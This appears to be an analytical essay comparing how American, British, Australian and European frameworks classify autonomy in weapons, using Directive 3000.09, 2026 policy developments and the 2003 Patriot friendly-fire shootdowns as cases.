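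*Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) contains the fullest recent argument about human control, focusing on aircraft. Visser distinguishes command autonomy, functional autonomy and the operator's place in the loop. He accepts that software can interpret data and propose plans for a commander who has lost contact with headquarters. But he argues that a person must keep the authority to decide, because only a person can bear responsibility and because deciding whether an attack is proportionate requires human judgement.

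He illustrates this with three invented missions. In the first, two F-35A pilots lose most of their communications on the way to bomb a fortified site. They weigh fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, decide to continue, and launch long-range missiles that refine their own approach and aim. In the second, Ghost Bat drones recommend a new formation when an unexpected threat appears, and the mission commander approves it. In the third, a Triton surveillance drone changes its sensor priorities when hostile ships arrive, while a human commander decides whether to recommend a strike.

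Visser concludes that AI should enable autonomous actions but not "implement autonomous decisions", yet the machines in his own missions make some decisions themselves. In the first mission, the missiles choose how to approach the target after the pilots release them. In Vine's terms, the pilots are in the loop for the launch but only start the loop for the flight. In the second, the commander lets the Ghost Bats make "micro-level manoeuvre decisions". The Triton's choice of which ships to keep watching is less visible but may matter more, because the commander may never notice a ship that it stops watching. The software makes no mistakes in any of the missions and the people make no bad decisions, so the missions illustrate a possible division of work but give no evidence that it would produce better results.

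A requirement for human judgement also needs wording that officers can apply. The Cove, the forum that published Milani's paper, has also published a comparison of American, British and NATO wording on human judgement and control over force. The comparison's title refers to a standard that "we", meaning Australia, have yet to choose.

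## Categories of autonomy in weapons policy

Australian commanders can move a weapon along the control axis of their grid to suit a mission. In American policy, the human role matters much earlier because it helps determine whether senior officials must approve a weapon before development. The Pentagon set out these rules in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. For some years, Britain reserved "autonomous" for a much smaller class of machines, so a weapon could count as autonomous under American policy but not under British policy.

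### The American categories

The directive is mainly about preventing accidents. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Possible causes include human error, faulty code, poor communications and enemy hacking, so a simple machine can be as much of a concern as a sophisticated one.

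An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 definition is almost identical. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which attack unless an operator overrides them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

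| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Sometimes nothing | A self-guiding missile that a crew fires at a ship they have identified |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon | Watch, and stop an attack | A gun that shoots at incoming rockets unless its crew stop it |
| Autonomous without supervision | Weapon | Nothing | A missile that circles over a valley and attacks any radar that switches on |

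These categories roughly match a person in, on and out of the loop. The self-guiding missile is an exception, because it counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship, even though nobody can call it back. Human Rights Watch (2023) also describes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. The category therefore includes both this missile and the Reaper drone, whose crew can change their minds until they fire.

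A weapon's category does not depend on its sophistication. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the American definition fits purely mechanical devices, including landmines. The directive does not apply to mines, however, or to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The software in the Defense Science Board's imagined exchange of cyber weapons would therefore not need approval under the directive, even if it attacked too fast for anyone to stop it.

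The hardest word to apply is "select". A crew that locates a particular radar and fires a radar-seeking missile at it has selected the target, whereas the missile selects the target if the crew sends it to circle over a valley. The case is less clear if the crew knows that the valley contains three radars and programs the missile to attack whichever it finds first. The three radars could count as a "specific group" of targets, which would make the missile semi-autonomous. The definition does not specify how large the group may be or how much the crew must know about it.

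### What review each category brings

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". US officials explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even the functions of a single weapon. They also explained that human judgement covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander might therefore satisfy the rule by choosing where and when to use the weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop".

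The directive requires realistic testing, which Ilachinski found missing in practice. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must examine it again, which partly addresses Ilachinski's complaint about machines that learn in service.

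Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already included both stages. Under the 2023 version, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both stages. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

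| Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Normally not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed for certain defensive uses against objects; otherwise needed |
| Autonomous without supervision | Needed, with few exceptions |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress when this happens.

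The exemption from senior review for supervised weapons widened in 2023. It had covered the defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. Breaking Defense reported that the new text also covered weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles, as long as they attacked equipment and not people. An analyst it interviewed thought this would make it easier to develop an armed robot dog. A robot dog that automatically shot down drones attacking it could be exempt, but it would need approval if it selected soldiers as targets. The directive sorts weapons partly by what they attack, even though its three definitions mention only who selects the target.

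Observers disagreed about how much the revision had changed. In *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) saw greater clarity but no substantial change. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) thought the revision seemed meant to help the Pentagon bring such weapons into service. Both have a point, because the definitions hardly changed but one kind of weapon became easier to approve. Human Rights Watch objected more broadly that the directive, however clear, was an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

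The review also gives developers a reason to keep an operator in the process, whether or not the operator contributes much. Suppose a program finds twenty targets and an officer approves them all within a minute. The officer has formally selected them, so the weapon that attacks them is semi-autonomous and normally avoids senior review. If the program chose the same targets by itself, the weapon would be autonomous, even though the two cases may differ very little in how much human judgement they involve.

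### Britain's definition and what replaced it

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a definition that Article 36 criticised. This definition depends on what the machine can understand, while the American one depends on what the operator still has to do, so they classify the same weapons differently.

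| Weapon | American directive | British doctrine of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a radar its crew has located | Semi-autonomous | Automated |
| The same missile, sent to circle over a valley | Autonomous | Automated |
| Imaginary drone that understands the purpose of its orders and selects its own targets | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The same drone, if it can attack only targets that a person selects | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

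The second row shows the loophole Article 36 described. Britain could buy the circling missile without breaking its promise, while an American official would have to treat it as autonomous. The last row shows the opposite result, which people rarely mention because no such drone exists. The two countries' definitions therefore differed in more than strictness, since Britain graded weapons on the cognitive axis and the United States on the operational axis.

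According to Lundgren and Wood, the 2022 doctrine *UK Air Power* replaced Britain's 2017 document and softened its definition, though the new definition is still narrower than the American one. The doctrine also repeats Britain's promise, but applies it to "armed autonomous aircraft systems" instead of "fully autonomous weapon systems". That wording is natural in a document about air power, but readers should not take it as a promise about ships or ground robots. The five grades in the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, published the same year, do not require a machine to understand intent, even at the highest grade. A British official who calls a weapon autonomous in 2026 should therefore say which document's definition they are using.

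Lundgren and Wood criticise Britain's 2017 definition for seeming to serve a political aim. They think a definition should not settle in advance whether the thing it describes exists, which is a reasonable test that the British definition fails. They also think the American definition is too broad. Read literally, it could include the "bat bombs" of the Second World War, which relied on live bats, as well as modern combat dogs and even human soldiers. Britain therefore had some reason to want a narrower definition, but the one it chose was too narrow to be useful.

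### The European proposal

The European Defence Agency has proposed grading "autonomy as a function". Each task would get a grade, such as supervised, collaborative or fully autonomous, and the appropriate grade would depend on the mission phase. A classification would also record the system's capabilities, limitations and operating environment.

If the circling missile had a radio link, for example, it might be fully autonomous in flight and in its search for radars, but supervised in its attack. An aviation regulator could use the flight grade to decide whether the missile may share airspace with airliners, and a weapons lawyer could use the attack grade. If the enemy jammed the link, the attack grade would have to change, but the flight grade would not.

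The American directive already works somewhat like this, except that it considers only two functions, selecting targets and engaging them. That makes it less informative than the European scheme but easier to apply, since an official can determine with a few questions whether a weapon needs senior approval. The European proposal does not single out any function as decisive. It also leaves "collaborative" undefined, so two governments could use the word for quite different arrangements. In one, the machine might suggest targets for a person to choose from, while in the other, both might choose targets independently.

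A government that adopted the scheme would still have to decide which grades require approval for which functions. The scheme would help it explain that decision and would make hidden differences easier to find.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report.

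The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area.

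The doctrine uses "in the loop" more loosely than usual, since the term normally requires a person to approve each attack. A person who launches the circling missile has initiated an action, but the missile then chooses the radar. This would count as "human starts the loop" in Australia's grid, which is its term for a person out of the loop. If officials applied the doctrine literally, they could classify a person as in the loop of a weapon that is autonomous under the directive.

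When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This answer describes current practice, so it is compatible with a doctrine about future operations. But people could disagree about which decisions are "critical". For example, choosing which of two identical radars to attack first may not seem critical, but it could if one of them is beside a school.

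The doctrine also covers much more than weapons. Staff may use AI to collect information, compare reports from several sensors or recommend a target long before anyone fires. If a program adds a building to a target list and an officer later approves the attack, AI initiated the process, but the weapon remains semi-autonomous. Much of the move the doctrine describes could therefore happen without changing any weapon's category or triggering a senior review.

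### A deadline for the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and ties it to the changing capabilities of AI.

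The memorandum requires the update to be consistent with a general policy that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not define an autonomous weapon or specify how the Pentagon should change its categories. "Controllability" here means that people can monitor a system and its results, and take corrective action when necessary. An operator-supervised weapon meets this standard if its operator has enough time to intervene. A weapon with no radio link would have difficulty meeting it, unless correcting the software before the next launch counts as corrective action. A strict reading of the memorandum thus conflicts with the targeting doctrine's suggestion that the armed forces may need completely autonomous systems.

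US Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. His questions, which the Office of Senator Gallego summarised, also covered attacks on friendly forces, the safety of civilians in countries that host American troops, and enemies who might deliberately cause an incident to turn those countries against the United States. These are sensible questions about a hurried revision, but the memorandum does not order shorter testing. It calls for both rigorous testing and faster adoption, and leaves officials to reconcile the two.

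The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. In a draft dated 3 November, two months after the deadline, Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 definition as the department's own. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine. However, the law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change. Until a new text appears, the 2023 categories are the best public guide to American policy.

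Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed rules for autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The House committee's shorter version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The Senate committee's approach would make the rules harder for a later defence secretary to change, but mistakes in the definitions would also be harder to correct.

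In its 2023 announcement, the Department of Defense listed consistency with its "Responsible AI" strategy among the requirements for weapons that use AI, but government auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the strategy's implementation plan were incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten positions in February, and that its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. A weapon can be in the right category and still receive a poor review if too few people are available to do the review.

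### A command for "autonomous warfare"

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, described this as the creation of a new command. But according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the memorandum he issued that day only set up a project to establish a path to the command by 1 October 2027, and the command was still a concept. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

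Two months later, the project's leaders issued an internal memo with further deadlines, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. One deadline was to name a candidate for commander by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, which also described support in Congress as uncertain.

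The command's name uses "autonomous" more broadly than the directive does. The Army's plans under the project include boats that carry supplies, machines that clear obstacles, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles that work together. The directive does not cover an unarmed supply boat, and it classes an armed vehicle whose crew select every target as semi-autonomous. Someone who reads that the command has bought 10,000 "autonomous systems" would therefore not know whether any can choose a target. A public count by category would make this clear.

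The organisation could still affect how officials apply the categories. Its planners are to develop a buying process with rapid testing and fielding, but the directive requires senior approval twice for some weapons. This gives programme managers a reason to prefer semi-autonomous weapons or to press for more exemptions.

### Proposals to repair the definitions

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should tighten its existing categories. One problem he raises is a weapon that could operate autonomously but that the armed forces field as semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. For example, a drone might have software to choose tanks as targets, but also a setting that makes it wait for an operator. The word "can" in the directive suggests that the drone is autonomous, but its operators' use of it suggests that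 it is semi-autonomous.

Here, the choice between classifying the drone by capability and by permission affects safety. If officials classify it by its current setting, a commander could change the setting during a war, when there is little time for review. If they classify it by what its software can do, they can test the autonomous mode beforehand, even if nobody plans to use it. The second rule is safer, but it would bring many more weapons into the review, since a software update might give almost any guided weapon such a mode. An update to the directive could address this by covering only modes that engineers have built and requiring a new review before anyone installs another. This change would be fairly small, which supports Tan's view that the categories do not need replacing.

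To address cases where an officer approves twenty targets in a minute, *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, would treat the software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would examine the program that recommends targets together with the missile and the officer's screen. They could ask how often the program is wrong, and whether the officer has enough time and information to notice its errors.

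This proposal matches the point at which many decisions are made more closely than the present categories do, but its boundary is difficult to draw. A targeting program may use maps, weather forecasts and intelligence databases that hundreds of other programs also use. If all of these count as part of the weapon, correcting a map could require a new weapons review. If none do, an error in the map could send a missile to the wrong building without any reviewer having looked for it. Officials would need a rule about which parts count, perhaps based on whether an error could change the target without anyone noticing.

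Lundgren and Wood propose a neutral base definition to which lawyers, engineers and officials can add the terms they need, and argue against looking for one perfect definition. The base should not depend on whether a weapon is defensive, whether it attacks people, or whether it can learn during use. They reasonably leave out learning because a weapon that rewrites its own program in battle is almost certainly impossible to test adequately, so a definition that required this ability would make every autonomous weapon unacceptable before the debate began.

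In 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to define lethal autonomous weapons partly as ones "capable of" attacking a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this wording could include a weapon that attacks only objects, because falling debris can kill people. A modular definition could record separately what the weapon aims at and what else it may harm.

For the circling missile, such a description might be "an autonomous weapon that attacks radars, has no link to an operator after launch, and operates for two hours within a fixed area". British and American officials could agree on every part of this, even if they disagreed about whether to buy the missile. The description could also give a level of autonomy for each function, but it would need to name the scale, since "Level 5" means different things to Joyce and to the Mitchell Institute. This approach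 helps make disagreements explicit, but it is less useful for a treaty or a senior review, where somebody must decide which combinations to forbid or approve.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, focus more on the person's role than on the weapon's definition. Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a stronger standard than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong aim for advanced machines because it assumes the machines have little autonomy and people manage them in detail. Like Vine, they separate command from control, and they prefer command, in which a person sets the purpose and the acceptable risk but leaves the method to subordinates. Western armies call this "mission command" when the subordinates are human.

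The proposal suits a commander with fifty drones, who cannot steer them all but can tell them which road to watch and where they must not go. It would also make the commander answer for those orders. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the reason for an order and can act sensibly when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues themselves give a mixed answer on whether machines can satisfy several of its principles. The circling missile cannot satisfy them, and would attack a radar that friendly troops had just captured unless someone had programmed it to recognise the troops. A soldier would probably realise that the attack no longer served its purpose.

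A machine that could fully take part in mission command would have to understand its commander's intent. That was Britain's test for autonomy in 2017, so the machine would be the kind of weapon Britain had promised not to develop. For simpler machines, "command" may mean little more than setting limits before launch, and the directive already allows a commander to exercise judgement in this way. Meaningful human command would therefore be more useful for explaining a commander's duties than for sorting weapons into categories.

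None of these proposals gives much weight to how difficult the physical setting is, which is Ramos's main concern in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He thinks weapons that select their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse their sensors. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The same software with the same supervision would be in the same American category in both settings, though its chance of killing the wrong person could be very different.

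Ramos bases his argument on a mistake he made in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his platoon to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but still wants a person to make the final decision. His experience is more direct evidence for using AI in this way than for leaving the final decision to a person, because the person in the loop knew the ground and took responsibility, and the attack still hit the wrong people. To show that a machine should not have made the decision, he would need evidence that it would have made such mistakes more often, or an argument that a person should decide even if the machine erred no more often than a person.

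## Three systems classed under every framework

A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode is hard to place on any autonomy scale, and two simpler systems make useful comparisons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because a computer had generated false reports of missiles.

One system is an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that a crew flies by remote control. If its radio link fails, it follows a stored route back to base without anyone's approval. Another is planning software that cannot issue orders. It works out several courses of action for an operation, ranks them and shows the list to a commander, who may choose any or none.

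### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has two operating modes, described in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies an object, people add information from other sources, and an operator can abort a missile in flight. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

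One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. Operators also have few points at which they can influence an engagement in this mode. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

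In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army came to trust the mode, and afterwards gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley argued for caution in a 1992 paper, which by his own account had no effect.

### The two aircraft of 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight at them. They had about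 one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent it a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

The computer had identified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were broad and covered the many such missiles available around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Had the battery's crew waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

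The crew also could not see much beyond their own radar. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The ministry's summary states that the crew launched the missile, but does not give the battery's engagement mode. FlightGlobal reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", which readers could easily misunderstand as meaning that the computer fired by itself. The American investigation also treated the shot as the crew's. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its finding that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

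After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

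Accounts differ on how the jet became the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Hawley thinks they fired at a false track, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, nobody on the ground selected the aircraft, and an official applying the American directive would have trouble saying who or what did.

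Hawley does not say how long the crews had in the second case. The commanding general at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

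Hawley's view has good support. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air. Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that he was right in 1992, but the British board also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

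### Whether Patriot had too much autonomy

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the Board describes as a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. With that many sorties, even a classifier that mistook only one in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew who trusted every alarm would fire at friendly aircraft nearly a third of the time.

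The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised this as the Pentagon having given Patriot "too much autonomy". That description fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew apparently decided to fire, so requiring their approval would have changed nothing. Narrower criteria or a working data link might have saved the airmen without changing the battery's level of autonomy.

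Massie's case for delegating to Patriot in a cleared area covers the operational axis, because it concerns what commanders delegate, and part of the physical axis, because removing friendly aircraft simplifies the setting. It leaves out the cognitive axis, because if everything in the area is hostile, the computer hardly needs to identify anything, which is the task that went wrong in 2003.

The Defense Science Board's 2012 report lists "avoidable collateral damage in friendly fire events" and system failures that people attribute to human error among the signs that designers have divided responsibility badly. Both fit the F/A-18 case well. The Board's echelon view would also help an investigator notice that the battalion and its batteries understood "ready" differently. But none of the Board's three views covers radar interference or crowded airspace, so the framework lacks a physical axis.

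Hawley covers all three axes, discussing how the software handles ambiguous tracks, how the skies Safeguard and Patriot operated in differed, and what commanders and crews thought they had authorised. He does not propose a scale. His main remedies are better training, building trust gradually and testing earlier with real operators.

### The placements

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a placement that comes directly from a published description or example. The other placements are inferences from each framework's definitions. "Then" separates the reconnaissance aircraft's grade under remote control from its grade after the link fails.

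| Framework | Patriot in automatic mode | Reconnaissance aircraft | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, 1978 | 6 for firing | 1, then 10 | 3 or 4 |
| Four stages, 2000 | High at all four | Low at all four, then high for deciding and acting | High for analysing, medium for deciding, low for acting |
| Clough's aircraft levels, 2002 | No answer | 0, then 1 or 3 | No answer |
| PACT, 2002 | 4 or 5 | 0, then no answer | 1 or 2 |
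| Mitchell Institute levels, 2022 | No answer | Navigate 1, then 3; Mission 1 | No answer |
| ALFUS, 2007 | No answer | Independence 0, then 10 or 1–3 | No answer |
| Three views, 2012 | No level; battery and battalion echelons | No level; vehicle echelon | No level; team-leader† or commander echelon |
| Scharre's dimensions, 2015 | On the loop†; automated; when to fire | In the loop, then out; automated; how to get home | In the loop; automated or autonomous; which plans to suggest |
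| At rest or in motion, 2016 | Both | Neither, then in motion | At rest† |
| Work's five kinds, 2015 | Assisted human operations† or autonomous weapons | Assisted human operations† or combat teaming | Human-machine collaboration† |
| Grid of mental and manual tasks, 2016 | Manual; repetitive in a cleared area†, unique in a crowded sky | Manual; unique†, then repetitive | Mental†; unique or repetitive |
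| Australian Army classes, 2018 | Automatic | No class, then automatic | Automatic or autonomic |
| Milani's scale for armed robots | 3 for shooting | No answer | No answer |
| Australian grid, 2020 | Automatic, on the loop† | Remote control, then automatic with "human starts the loop" | Automatic or autonomic, in the loop |
| Australian Army levels, 2022 | Automatic by its actions, autonomic by the human role | Remotely operated, then automatic by its actions but autonomous by the human role | Autonomic by its task, automatic by the human role |
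| US directive, 2023 | Operator-supervised autonomous | No answer | No answer |
| British doctrine, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | 3 or 4 | 1, then 3 | 2 |
| European proposal | Fully autonomous tracking, supervised firing | No grade, then fully autonomous flight | Supervised or collaborative |

Few of the entries marked with a dagger refer to exactly these three systems. Vine places "certain self defence modes" of air-defence systems in the automatic class without naming Patriot. Massie discusses the Reaper and Predator, and his example of planning software is an "air-operations planner" that would offer a commander alternatives for the next day's flying. Hawley's account is the basis for classing Patriot's operator as on the loop.

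The frameworks disagree most strikingly over Patriot. The same battery in the same mode is classed as automatic in Australia, autonomous in the United States and not autonomous under Britain's 2017 definition. American and British officers could therefore describe the same joint air-defence plan in contradictory terms, each correctly under their own country's definition.

Five of the nineteen frameworks don't cover the planning software, because their designers had vehicles or weapons in mind. At the other extreme, the 2012 report counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, and gives generating optimal plans as an example. By that definition the software is autonomous, even though it can only make suggestions.

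### Five sources of ambiguity

Some systems seem to fit two levels because one number is being used for several functions. On the ten-level scale, Patriot is at level 6 for firing, because the operator has a veto. It is at level 7 or higher for classifying a track, because the computer does this before showing the operator the result. A report that gave only level 6 would leave out classification, the function that failed when Patriot misidentified the Tornado. Williams and Scharre criticised the use of a single level for a whole system in 2015. Grading each function separately would avoid the problem.

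A grade can also mix up capability and permission. Patriot's software could do much the same things throughout the invasion, but its permission to fire changed twice. The batteries began with their launchers ready to fire, then had to keep them on standby. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot from engaging anything without specific approval, even in self-defence. The battery would have stayed at one level on a capability scale, but its PACT level would have fallen to 3, at which the computer must wait for authorisation.

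Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness deals with part of this. The F/A-18 case adds a complication, because the tactical director thought he was giving the battery less freedom to act than its settings allowed. He seems to have expected another decision before launch. On the ten-level scale, he acted as if the battery were at level 5, where it waits for approval, when it was at level 6. An accurate label in the manual would not have helped him unless he also knew the current setting.

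The reconnaissance aircraft's level changes with the phase of its mission, so assigning one level to the whole vehicle is misleading. The aircraft is at level 1 for most of its flight. When the link fails, it moves to level 10, because nobody can approve, veto or even hear about its decision to turn for home. Level 10 is correct for that decision, but it puts a simple stored route four levels above Patriot. The Defense Science Board objected to whole-vehicle levels for this reason in 2012. A buyer who saw "level 10" in a brochure might reject a safety feature by mistake.

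When the planning software fits two classes, the cause is usually an unclear border between them. On the ten-level scale, software that presents a shortlist is at level 3 and software that recommends one plan is at level 4, but a ranked list does both. Whether a tired commander treats the top entry as a recommendation may depend on how large it appears on the screen. The border between automatic and autonomic is also unclear, as Milani warned, because it depends on how the software calculates its ranking, which the commander cannot see.

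Finally, people treat ordinal numbers as quantities. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft flies for 19 hours under remote control and one hour on its own. Weighted by time, its average on the ten-level scale is:

(19 × 1 + 1 × 10) ÷ 20 = 1.45

This suggests that the aircraft always does a little for its crew, which isn't true at any point in the flight. The phrase "too much autonomy" is similarly misleading because it implies a single amount that the Pentagon could reduce, but the Board had asked for changes to particular parts of Patriot's software, displays and training.

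Grading each function in each mission phase would remove two of these problems, and a rule against averaging would remove another. Better definitions would make some borders clearer, though probably never all of them. Permission is the hardest problem because it can change within minutes, so a written classification can be out of date before anyone reads it.

### The axis that frameworks cover least

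Sorting the main frameworks by axis shows a clear imbalance.

| Axis | Frameworks that grade it directly | Frameworks that cover part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Ten levels, four stages, Clough, Mitchell Institute, three views, Scharre, Australian grid, British doctrine of 2017 | PACT, ALFUS, rest and motion, grid of mental and manual tasks |
| Physical | ALFUS | Clough, Mitchell Institute, rest and motion, grid of mental and manual tasks, European proposal |
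| Operational | PACT, three views, Scharre, Australian grid, US directive | Ten levels, Mitchell Institute, ALFUS, grid of mental and manual tasks, British AI strategy, European proposal |

The cognitive axis has the widest coverage, which is natural for scales that began as ways to divide decisions between people and computers. Many frameworks also cover the operational axis, but mostly in terms of whether a person must approve an action. The three views of 2012 are unusual in including echelon, without which it is hard to describe what went wrong between the battalion and its batteries.

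Only ALFUS scores the difficulty of the physical setting directly, and Patriot shows the danger of ignoring it. Engineers took control logic from Safeguard and used it in Patriot at lower altitudes, in busier airspace, where a system with the same role for its operator was much more likely to hit friendly aircraft. Nearly every scale in the table would have given Safeguard and Patriot's automatic mode the same grade, and Hawley thinks the Army's failure to consider the difference in setting contributed to the deaths in 2003. A designer could still fairly say that a commander should assess the setting separately, because it depends on the place rather than the machine and may change during a single flight.

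Applying ALFUS would not have revealed the problem either, because its definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles. Clutter is also hard to place on one axis, because it is a feature of the setting but causes harm by making objects harder to identify, which is a cognitive task. A short written condition, such as "Automatic mode, only in airspace clear of friendly aircraft", may be more useful here than another score. A Patriot crew would have learned more from that condition than from any number in the table, provided that someone had checked the airspace.
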